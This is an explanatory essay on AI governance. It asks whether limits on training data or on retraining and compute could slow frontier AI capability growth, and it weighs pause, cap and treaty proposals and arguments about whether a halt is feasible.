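# Can AI capability growth be slowed by restricting training data, or only by limiting how models are retrained?

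## How AI models gain capability, and where a limit could apply

An AI model's capability is what it can do, measured by its success on tasks such as answering exam questions or fixing software bugs. Developers raise capability mainly through training, in which a computer runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Capability growth is the rise over time in the highest capability any model has reached, and a frontier model is one at or near that level.

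Many people who reject a halt to AI development still want capability growth to slow. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but still asked the industry to slow down. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, also said that "pacing", the usual word for a deliberate slowdown, does not mean stopping, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

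There is much less agreement about what to limit. Some people would start with the data. *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that requiring licenses for training data would severely shrink the supply and so reduce what language models can do. Another LessWrong post, *How promising are legal avenues to restrict AI training data*, is about whether legal obstacles could limit or delay AI more generally.

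Other proposals would restrict training itself, or what companies do with the trained models. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests limiting the share of computing power that companies may spend on developing models, or keeping the newest models out of AI research. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants developers to commit to a ceiling on the first stage of training until they can better monitor the resulting models. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself took up the idea eight days later. Amodei would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

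To judge whether restricting data could slow capability growth by itself, or whether limits on retraining are needed, we need to know at which stages a model gains capability. Retraining here means any process that changes a model's internal numbers or trains a successor.

### From raw data to a working product

Work on a hypothetical AI programming assistant starts with training data, before any model exists. Developers and data workers collect text, code and images from across the internet, delete duplicates, filter out harmful material and put the rest into a uniform format. They can also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Software then splits the text into tokens, the units the model reads and predicts, which are usually words or parts of words.

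Pretraining comes next. The model starts as a large set of parameters (also called weights), the adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. Their starting values are useless. The model receives a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that might follow. Suppose the text contains the line "17 × 3 = 51", and the model has received everything up to and including the equals sign. Early in training, it might give "51" a probability of 0.05 and spread the rest over other numbers and some nonsense. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make "51" more likely. It then does the same for the next token, and so on through billions or trillions of examples.

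The standard measure of the error is the loss. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better. Researchers also call it log-perplexity, because raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

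Developers compute the loss on text that they kept out of training, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising. Having memorised "17 × 3 = 51" is no help with "17 × 43 =" in an unfamiliar document. Parameters that carry out multiplication help with both, and this is roughly why a better predictor tends to be a more capable model. (Comparisons between models need some care: as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* explains, the models should face the same dataset, divided into tokens in the same way.)

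Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP, the size GPT-5 would have needed to continue the trend of its predecessors, would take a standard laptop 30 million years. Developers finish real runs in weeks or months by using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at once.

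Pretraining produces the base model, which has learned a lot about programming but is not yet an assistant. If a user asks it how to fix a bug, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions in the style of a web forum.

Post-training covers every change to the parameters after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to programming questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and code, an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Models can also supply the examples. Training data produced by a model is called synthetic data, and training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The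 *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models by distillation with as few as 1,000 examples.

Once training stops, the model's parameters stay fixed during inference, when it runs to produce outputs, but its performance on tasks can still improve. A reasoning system writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers, and using more computation on those steps can produce a better answer. Developers also add software, called scaffolding, that lets the model plan, search the web and run code. After release, they collect feedback and fine-tune the model again, which keeps it up to date without a new pretraining run and lets capability accumulate from round to round.

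### The inputs to capability, and where each limit acts

This account covers five inputs to AI capability. Developers bring data, compute and algorithms to training. They can also spend effort on the other two inputs, post-training and inference, which both draw on the same chips as pretraining. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described this division of chips to Transformer as a three-way trade-off.

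Algorithms are the hardest of the five to match to a limit. A better training recipe raises algorithmic efficiency, the capability gained from a given amount of training compute, so a developer can benefit without more data or chips. But companies find better recipes by testing them, often in small training runs. A limit on all training runs would therefore also slow the search for better recipes, though a limit on only large runs would mostly not affect it.

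A data limit restricts the amount, sources, or subjects of the data developers may train on. A retraining limit restricts whether a training run may start, how large it may be, how often runs may happen, or what a developer must show before starting one.

| Stage | The parameters | A data limit | A retraining limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data collection | Do not exist yet | Restricts what developers may gather, buy or keep | Has no direct effect |
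| Pretraining | Take their first useful values | Restricts the amount and kind of data in the run | Restricts the run's start, size or timing |
| Post-training | Change further | Restricts outside examples and ratings; covers the model's own attempts only if the rule counts generated data | Restricts each further round |
| Inference | Stay fixed | Has no direct effect | Has no direct effect |
| Updates after release | Change again | Restricts training on feedback and customer logs | Restricts each update |

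Developers have already limited their own retraining at two of these stages. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Altman said publicly in September that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise capability meaningfully. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or run is safe enough to proceed. A company could take either step without changing its dataset.

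Which stage to limit depends partly on what one thinks post-training does. Pachocki treats pretraining as the step that creates a model's intelligence, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to draw out abilities latent in the base model. If he is right, a ceiling on pretraining would limit most of the capability that matters, and the loss is a sensible measure for setting it. But he concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning increases capability drastically without lowering the loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likes the metric but objects that it misses "at least half the picture" because it measures only pretraining.

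This dispute is partly about what "capability" means. If it means success on tasks, then an ability that nobody could get out of the base model is a new capability once post-training brings it out, even if it was already latent in that model. A ceiling on pretraining loss would not capture this gain.

### Why the two options overlap

Restricting training data is one way to limit retraining, because every form of retraining uses data, and a rule that takes data away also constrains the runs that would have used it. A rule can also limit retraining without restricting data, for example by allowing each company only one pretraining run a year.

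Retraining limits also cover more than data restrictions do, because training can generate its own data. Suppose a developer gives the programming assistant a problem and a set of tests. The model writes a hundred programs, twelve pass, and training then shifts the model's parameters towards those twelve. A rule about scraping or licensing would not apply, because the developer neither collected the programs from a website nor bought them from a publisher. A rule about reinforcement learning runs would still cover this training. Legislators could extend the data rule to generated data, but it would then limit how much reinforcement learning a company may do, making it a retraining limit as well.

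AI Futures Project found the same overlap when it started from a limit on compute. One of its options would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, for example 70%, on serving outside customers, and about another 25% on safety research that they publish. Little would remain for training more capable models. The group noticed that a company could get around this by having an outside firm generate synthetic data or run reinforcement learning attempts and send back the graded results, or by training on logs of its own customers' use. The proposal therefore also bans buying AI-generated data and training on customer data. The group warns that even if all compute went to customers, companies might generate data early and save it for later training.

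With distillation, whom a limit affects matters more than what type of limit it is. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one that already exists, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, but it does help others catch up. A ban on training with a competitor's outputs is a data limit that would mostly slow the companies behind the leader.

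### Two claims to test separately

Restricting training data can slow capability growth only if developers cannot affordably make up for the missing data with synthetic data, more compute or better algorithms. Researchers can estimate the effect of a shortage using fitted equations that relate a model's loss to the amount of training data.

Restricting training data could slow capability growth by delaying it once or by lowering its rate. Suppose a licensing rule removes half of the usable text overnight, making the next model weaker than it would have been. If improvement then resumes at the old rate, the rule has set the frontier back by a fixed interval, perhaps a year. If the shortage also holds back each later model, the rate itself has fallen. The lower capability predicted in the LessWrong argument for licences is consistent with either outcome, though a one-time delay may still be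 worth having.

The other claim is that only limits on retraining can slow capability growth. Since restricting data is itself a way to limit retraining, the claim is more useful to test in a narrower form: data restrictions will do little unless rules also govern the number, size, timing or conditions of training runs. For this to be true, data restrictions must do little on their own, and limits on training runs must slow growth even though longer reasoning and better scaffolding can improve a model's results without changing its parameters.

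The claim that only limits on retraining can slow growth also rules out other kinds of measures. One AI Futures Project option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Amodei's waiting period is similar. Both restrict how companies use finished models but let them train new ones on any data, as long as the newest models do not help. If such a rule slowed growth by itself, that claim would be false even if data limits achieved nothing.

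## Stopping research, capping training and slowing growth

People use the word "pause" for anything from ending a field of research to delaying a single product launch. It helps to know which activity a limit on data or retraining would stop before asking whether it could slow capability growth. Five policies come up repeatedly in this debate, and each forbids something different.

- Ending AI research: nobody may study how models work or look for better ways to build them, at any scale.
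- Halting frontier training: nobody may start or continue a run that would produce a new frontier model or make an existing one more capable. The halt lasts for a set time or until some condition holds.
- Capping the size of training runs: nobody may spend more than a fixed amount of training compute on a model. A company that can build a better model within that amount may go ahead.
- Limiting the rate of growth: nobody may take too large a step at once. For example, a company's largest run this year might be at most twice the size of its largest run last year, with no final ceiling.
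- Restricting release: nobody may sell or publish certain models. Companies may still train them and use them internally.

The table shows how these policies would treat three pieces of work, given a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a growth limit of one doubling a year. In the first, a university group traces which parameters of a published model carry out multiplication, without training a new model. Researchers call this kind of work interpretability. In the second, a small team trains two small models, one with the usual method and one with a new method, to see which reaches the lower loss. Each run takes 10^20 FLOP, or about two hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. In the third, a company wants to start a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the size of its last one.

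| Policy | Interpretability study | Small training experiment | Frontier pretraining run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ending AI research | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Halting frontier training | Legal | Legal | Illegal until the halt ends |
| Capping the size of runs | Legal | Legal | Illegal unless the company shrinks it to 10^26 FLOP |
| Limiting the rate of growth | Legal | Legal | Illegal until the fourth year |
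| Restricting release | Legal | Legal | Legal, but the company may not sell the model |

Only a ban on research would stop the interpretability study, so the worry that a training cap would end safety research applies mostly to such a ban. The small experiment is harder to deal with, because four of the five policies would allow it even though its result could let the company get much more out of its next large run.

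Restricting release probably slows capability growth the least. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis of what happens after a limit on training ends, notes that developers who learn mainly from training can keep learning how to build stronger models without releasing any. They would lose revenue that helps pay for the next training run. The public would also have less chance to get used to each new level of capability.

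### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures.

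The signatories wanted research to continue, with the aim of making existing systems more accurate, safe and interpretable, among other things. They said they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". Fortune (2023) correctly reported that labs could go on refining the systems they already had, but many people still thought the letter called for a ban on research. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, complained of "a lot of misunderstanding" on this point in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*.

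Some of the confusion came from the letter, which did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date, suggested using training compute as a proxy, so that the pause could apply to runs above some threshold. On that reading, the signatories were asking for a temporary cap on training compute at about GPT-4's level.

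The signatories also endorsed a limit on growth. OpenAI had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models", and the signatories replied that this point had come. But the six-month pause they called for wouldn't limit the rate of growth afterwards, and they didn't propose a rate.

The letter's limit was based on model size, so labs could still make GPT-4 more capable through post-training, which the signatories encouraged.

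### Aguirre's hard limit on compute

In *Close the Gates* (2024), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, proposes "an indefinite hard limit" on the total compute that goes into any one model. In his worked example, the limit is 10^26 FLOP, about five times his estimate for GPT-4. He also proposes limiting the speed at which a finished model may run to 10^16 FLOP per second. By his rough estimate, a model like GPT-4 needs between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP per second to handle text as fast as a person does.

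Aguirre's total would include the compute used to prepare the data and to create any earlier model that the developer uses in making the new one. Otherwise a company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, declare it finished, and use it as the starting point for another run of the same size. He also notes that developers need considerably less compute if they start from an existing model, either by training it further or by using it to train the new one. A cap that ignored earlier models would therefore fail to limit much of what retraining can add.

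He chooses compute because it has been a good proxy for the capability of general-purpose systems, it is easy to count and audit, and the necessary chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make. Under his proposal, the United States would first ask companies to stop all runs above the limit, then require them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and later negotiate an international agreement with an agency to oversee it. Research and the development of smaller models "can continue unimpeded".

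*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* describes a similar cap, a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs beyond a critical threshold by restricting access to chips or building controls into the hardware. *International Agreements on AI Safety (2025)*, a review of treaty proposals, found that these generally favour lower thresholds than existing legislation and other prominent proposals. It also reports that experts disagree about whether a threshold should count only pretraining or also post-training and inference.

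### Can research continue without raising capability?

Aguirre leaves research unrestricted because he expects the cap on training to account for most of the slowdown in capability growth, at least at first. How much the cap slows growth depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It measures how much compute a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model with the methods of a fixed starting year. If a run uses 10^25 FLOP and today's methods are three times as efficient as those of the starting year, its effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

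*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a figure of 3x a year for efficiency growth and cites an estimate by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán that training compute grows 4x to 5x a year. If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15x a year. If a cap then stops the growth in training compute and changes nothing else, effective compute still grows 3x a year.

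On a log scale, the cap removes about 60% of the growth in effective compute. A log scale gives a fairer comparison than the raw figures, which suggest a cut of four-fifths, because multiplying compute by a given factor tends to bring a similar improvement in loss each time. The share of growth that remains is log 3 / log 15, or about 0.41. Effective compute would take 2.6 years to grow a thousandfold without the cap and 6.3 years with it.

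The answer depends heavily on the efficiency estimate, which varies with the task and the period. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by 2.5x a year. At that rate, 36% of the growth would remain. If efficiency improved only 1.5x a year, the share would be 20%, and at 10x a year it would be 59%. Efficiency can also improve in large jumps that an average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reduced the compute needed by 7.2x on its own, which is nearly two years of progress at 3x a year.

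The calculation also assumes that a developer below the cap gets the full benefit of each new method. AI Impacts doubts this, saying that some algorithmic improvements only work at scale and others only become the best choice in larger runs. For example, a hypothetical method might save nothing in a run of 10^22 FLOP, halve the compute needed at 10^24 and cut it to a tenth at 10^27. Developers capped at 10^24 would get only the halving. If such effects reduced usable efficiency growth from 3x to 1.5x a year, only 15% of the original 15x growth would remain on the log scale. A cap could then slow growth much more than the simple calculation suggests. But AI Impacts doesn't measure the effect, so the 15% is only an illustration.

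A cap on training could also speed up efficiency gains, because a company that may not train larger models might put more effort into efficiency. AI Impacts finds this implausible because researchers do not switch easily from one kind of work to the other, labs are not held back by money, and labs already had every reason to find any savings they could. This reasoning seems weaker for chips than for staff and money. A cap on the size of each run does not limit the number of runs, so a company with a large data centre would have a lot of spare capacity for small experiments.

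### Why the MIRI draft restricts research as well

Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) until developers can build it safely. They think this may take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits, although they concede that the political will does not exist today.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
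| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, uses only techniques on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so its limits cover nearly every kind of retraining. It sets a lower threshold for older models because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of those models' parameters are public. Scher and colleagues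 reason that governments cannot stop people from using these models but can stop large modifications to them.

The proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the proposal describes as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The limit is slightly lower than that, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. But if efficiency improves 3x a year, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 after one year. After a little over four years, it could match what 10^26 FLOP produces now.

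A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold every year, and Aguirre would give his international agency the power to do so. His own limit would have to fall from 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, which is less than was used to train GPT-4. Scher and colleagues object that the chip clusters that inspectors must watch would shrink at the same rate. Eventually consumer computers would be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

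The draft aims to slow efficiency gains themselves by restricting research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or greatly reduce the compute needed to train them. It also restricts research into better AI chips and into training methods that spread a run across many sites to avoid monitoring. A technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

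Besides steady progress in efficiency, Scher and colleagues worry about another jump like the one the transformer brought, which could come with little warning. They also worry about an entirely different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips. A compute threshold would give little protection against either.

Under this draft, the university group could almost certainly continue its interpretability study. The small training experiment is well below every compute threshold, but it could still be illegal because of what the team is trying to find out. This rule is hard to write and to obey because a team often cannot know before an experiment whether the new method will save 5% of the compute or 90%. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea".

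Whether restricting research is necessary depends on the goal. A training cap that leaves even a fifth of the growth is not enough to keep capability below a fixed level for decades, so that goal also requires slowing research. If the goal is only slower growth, a cap alone could be acceptable, and small experiments could stay legal. Stretching a thousandfold increase from 2.6 years to 6.3 would already be a large slowdown.

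### What happens when a cap ends

A common objection to capping training compute is that it creates an overhang, a potential for rapid progress that builds up during the cap. While the cap is in force, chipmakers keep producing chips and companies keep getting richer. When it ends, developers can scale up very quickly, so several years of progress happen at once.

Suppose a cap holds the largest training run at 10^26 FLOP for three years, when it would otherwise have grown 5x a year to 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP, or 125 times as much. AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens after the cap is lifted. In one, developers catch up with the path they would have followed, and the largest run quickly grows 125-fold. In the other, growth resumes at its old rate and the largest run stays three years behind. AI Impacts thinks the real outcome would fall somewhere between the two but does not claim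 to know where.

A full catch-up is doubtful. Developers learn from each generation of models, so a training run of 10^28 FLOP should go better if the same lab did one of 10^27 a year earlier. Stronger models also bring in revenue, investment and talented staff, produce useful data, and speed up research. A lab under a cap would miss some of these benefits and start again from a weaker position.

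The jump also requires the cap to end suddenly or companies to find a way around it. If the government instead raises the cap a little each year, the increase is spread out. AI Impacts therefore recommends planning from the start for what will follow a cap, for example by letting it rise gradually or replacing it with safety audits of training runs.

Still, a sudden end is quite possible. A law can expire, a court can strike it down, or a government can abandon it for fear of a foreign rival. The jump that followed would come at a bad time. AI Impacts argues that time is most valuable to safety researchers shortly before very dangerous models appear, when they can study powerful systems and see more clearly what they are dealing with. Two years without progress followed by a jump could be worse for them than two years of steady progress. A cap may also let other companies catch up with the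 leading labs, leaving more companies at the frontier when it ends.

A three-year cap delays capability by less than three years, even with no catch-up afterward, because efficiency keeps improving. If efficiency improves 3x a year, effective compute grows 27-fold during the cap. Without the cap, it would have reached that level in 1.2 years, so the delay is about 1.8 years. The delay stays at 1.8 years if growth returns to its old rate once the cap ends, and any catch-up shortens it.

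A lasting limit on growth delays capability more each year it stays in force. If a rule lets training compute grow 2.5x a year instead of 5x, effective compute grows 7.5x instead of 15x, and capability falls another three months behind its old path every year. The delay passes one year in the fourth year and reaches 1.8 years after seven. But the limit also builds up an overhang. After seven years, the largest run would be 128 times smaller than it would have been without the limit, almost the same gap as after the three-year freeze, and a sudden repeal would carry the same risk of a jump in capability.

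## The argument that AI progress cannot be halted

Amodei wants AI progress to slow but not stop. In November 2026, he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

These are mostly reasons for not wanting a halt. Only the point about authoritarian states bears on whether a halt could happen, and it does so only if those states would carry on regardless. "AI progress cannot be halted" can mean at least four things, which need different evidence:

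- A halt is technically impossible: no rule could stop AI progress even if every government wanted it to.
- A halt is politically unattainable: governments and companies could stop, but they will never agree to.
- A halt is unsustainable: they might agree, but the halt would break down before it did much good.
- A halt is undesirable: it could work, but it would do more harm than good.

Of these claims, technical impossibility is the hardest to defend for frontier training, since a company can choose not to start a run. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but gives his own views, notes that the supply chain for the necessary chips has very few key companies, which gives governments something to control. Research into better algorithms is much harder to control. So the claim may be roughly true of a halt to all AI research, but it is weaker for a halt to frontier training.

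Arguments that a halt cannot be achieved or sustained usually rest on four premises: rivals will not stop, the methods are widely known, the rewards are too large to give up, and anyone who stops alone gives others the lead.

### Rivals will not stop

Writing in Time, Katja Grace of AI Impacts describes the worry that if a careful lab pauses, a more reckless one, perhaps in China, may end up deciding everyone's future. People often model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Both then race, although both would prefer that neither did.

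Carlsmith and Grace each argue that a serious risk of extinction changes the game. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives a simple version with two players who choose whether to build advanced AI. Building costs one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both players lose ten units. If they survive, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. Your expected payoffs are then:

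| | Your rival builds | Your rival holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

You lose less by building if your rival builds, but you do better to hold back if your rival does, because the chance of winning ten units only cancels out the chance of losing ten, and you still pay the cost of building. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is stable for both sides to race or for both to hold back, and which one happens depends largely on what each side expects of the other. Assuming that China will race can therefore help cause a race.

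Grace says the numbers are made up, and the result is sensitive to them. With her other numbers unchanged, building is better than holding back when the rival holds back, as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 45%. The game then becomes an ordinary arms race again. The median machine learning researcher in a survey she cites put the chance that AI destroys humanity at only 5–10%. But Grace also counts extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If it is more than eight times as bad, holding back is better even at a 10% risk, provided the rival does too.

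None of this helps much with a government that thinks the risk is imaginary. Carlsmith points out that such a government would race whatever others did, and might not want a deal in which everyone slowed down. The premise about rivals is therefore partly a prediction about what governments will believe, and their beliefs can change. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. That is some evidence that views are shifting at American companies, though supporting governments' ability to slow development is well short of agreeing to stop.

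### The methods are widely known

Even if the leading labs stopped, others might soon make the same discoveries. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that inventions tend to appear soon after their prerequisites do, whoever is working on them. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett et al. estimate that the compute for a GPT-4-level model became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

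But anyone who knows how to build a frontier model still needs the chips. A halt would also stop the leading labs from producing new methods for others to copy. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of something that already exists, because imitators have the designs and know that it works. On this view, preventing the next frontier model would be easier than keeping the current methods secret.

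A halt becomes harder to maintain each year because the same chips can train more capable models. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If the leading developer stops completely and a secret project continues with a tenth of its compute, the project needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3, halvings to catch up. With a hundredth, it needs about 6.6.

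| Secret project's compute, relative to the leader's | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

These times could be too short, since Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a halt reduces the number of researchers and the compute for experiments. They could also be too long if AI systems take over more of the research. He guesses that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building catastrophically dangerous AI, but he is much more doubtful about decades. So this premise is a good reason to expect a long halt to fail, but a fairly weak argument against a halt of two or three years.

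### The rewards are too large

Barnett and colleagues think physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the course of technology. This is a stronger claim than saying that rivals will catch up. In their view, any barriers people put up only delay the outcome.

They answer the obvious counterexamples by asking whether a technology has substitutes. The United States could nearly give up nuclear power because coal, oil and gas also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They argue that AI is more like nuclear weapons because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so a country that went without it would quickly fall behind.

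Grace replies that people often leave valuable technologies alone. Her favourite examples are human cloning and genetic modification, which might make a country more competitive but hardly anyone pursues, even without an explicit agreement between countries. When someone in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies, he went to prison. Economic incentives can also be weaker than they look. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

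Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like a real counterexample, but say that it would take decades or centuries to bring a meaningful advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. This seems right, but it narrows their thesis to the claim that governments cannot forgo a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages. They also concede that delaying or regulating such a technology may be possible, so someone who wants to slow capability growth could accept nearly all of this.

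They also have an interest in the conclusion, because they work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller, who shares much of their determinism, complains that they argue at length that technology determines how societies turn out but spend only a paragraph and a half on why full automation would be good.

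### Stopping alone hands over the lead

Some direct evidence supports this premise. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, reports that Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also warned in its stock market prospectus that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. Both statements come from Anthropic, which benefits from appearing to make sacrifices, but it is hardly surprising that such measures would slow a company relative to its competitors.

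A leader can stop without falling behind for as long as its lead lasts. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". If everyone has been racing, the lead may be small and the pause short.

Grace suggests that falling behind may sometimes be the better choice even when the other side is racing. In one of her models, AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom, your rival spends nothing on safety, and half the benefit of your safety work carries over to the rival. You do best by spending everything on safety and giving up any chance of winning, because getting the rival halfway to safety is worth more. This depends on the rival using your research, since a rival that ignored it would take the lead and be no safer.

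The premise also applies only to stopping alone. If everyone stopped together, in principle nobody would have to lose their relative position. Carlsmith is less sure this would hold in practice, because an international halt could give lagging countries time to catch up, or access to the leader's methods through inspections.

### The case for pausing anyway

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Eli Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The American government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, which could follow the group's own proposal, Plan A, or the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which he calls Plan S.

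If the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down. Under this plan, the United States would find out whether rivals will stop instead of assuming that they will, and would lose some of its lead if they do not.

In *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's scenario for how Plan A might go, the United States and China reach a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Development continues during the delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would keep scaling up slowly, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. So the best-known plan from people who want a pause now is mostly a plan to slow later growth.

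Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what his group recommends, so it isn't evidence that governments would agree to any of this. He also regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic rules should come first, since they are easier to pass and would make a deal more likely.

Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about how long it takes to make AI safe. In his earlier essay, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as intended. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. Lifland thinks it will take many years to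 be confident that superintelligent AI is safe, far longer than the American lead over China. The United States might be able to slow down enough on its own if Amodei is right, but it would need China's cooperation if Lifland is right.

It is hard to say who is right, because nobody has made a superintelligent system safe and so nobody knows how long that would take. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that care will make the risks very small.

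### Whether a halt would be worth its costs

Even a halt that worked perfectly would delay the benefits of AI. Carlsmith discusses a way to quantify this delay, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, a year's delay adds about a 0.75% chance that a person alive today will die before it arrives. For people alive today, the delay is worth it, roughly, if it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points.

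Someone who cares mainly about whether civilisation survives would accept a delay for a smaller reduction in AI risk. Carlsmith puts the risk of a civilisation-ending disaster from other causes at around 0.1% a year, so a year's delay would need to cut AI risk by only about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

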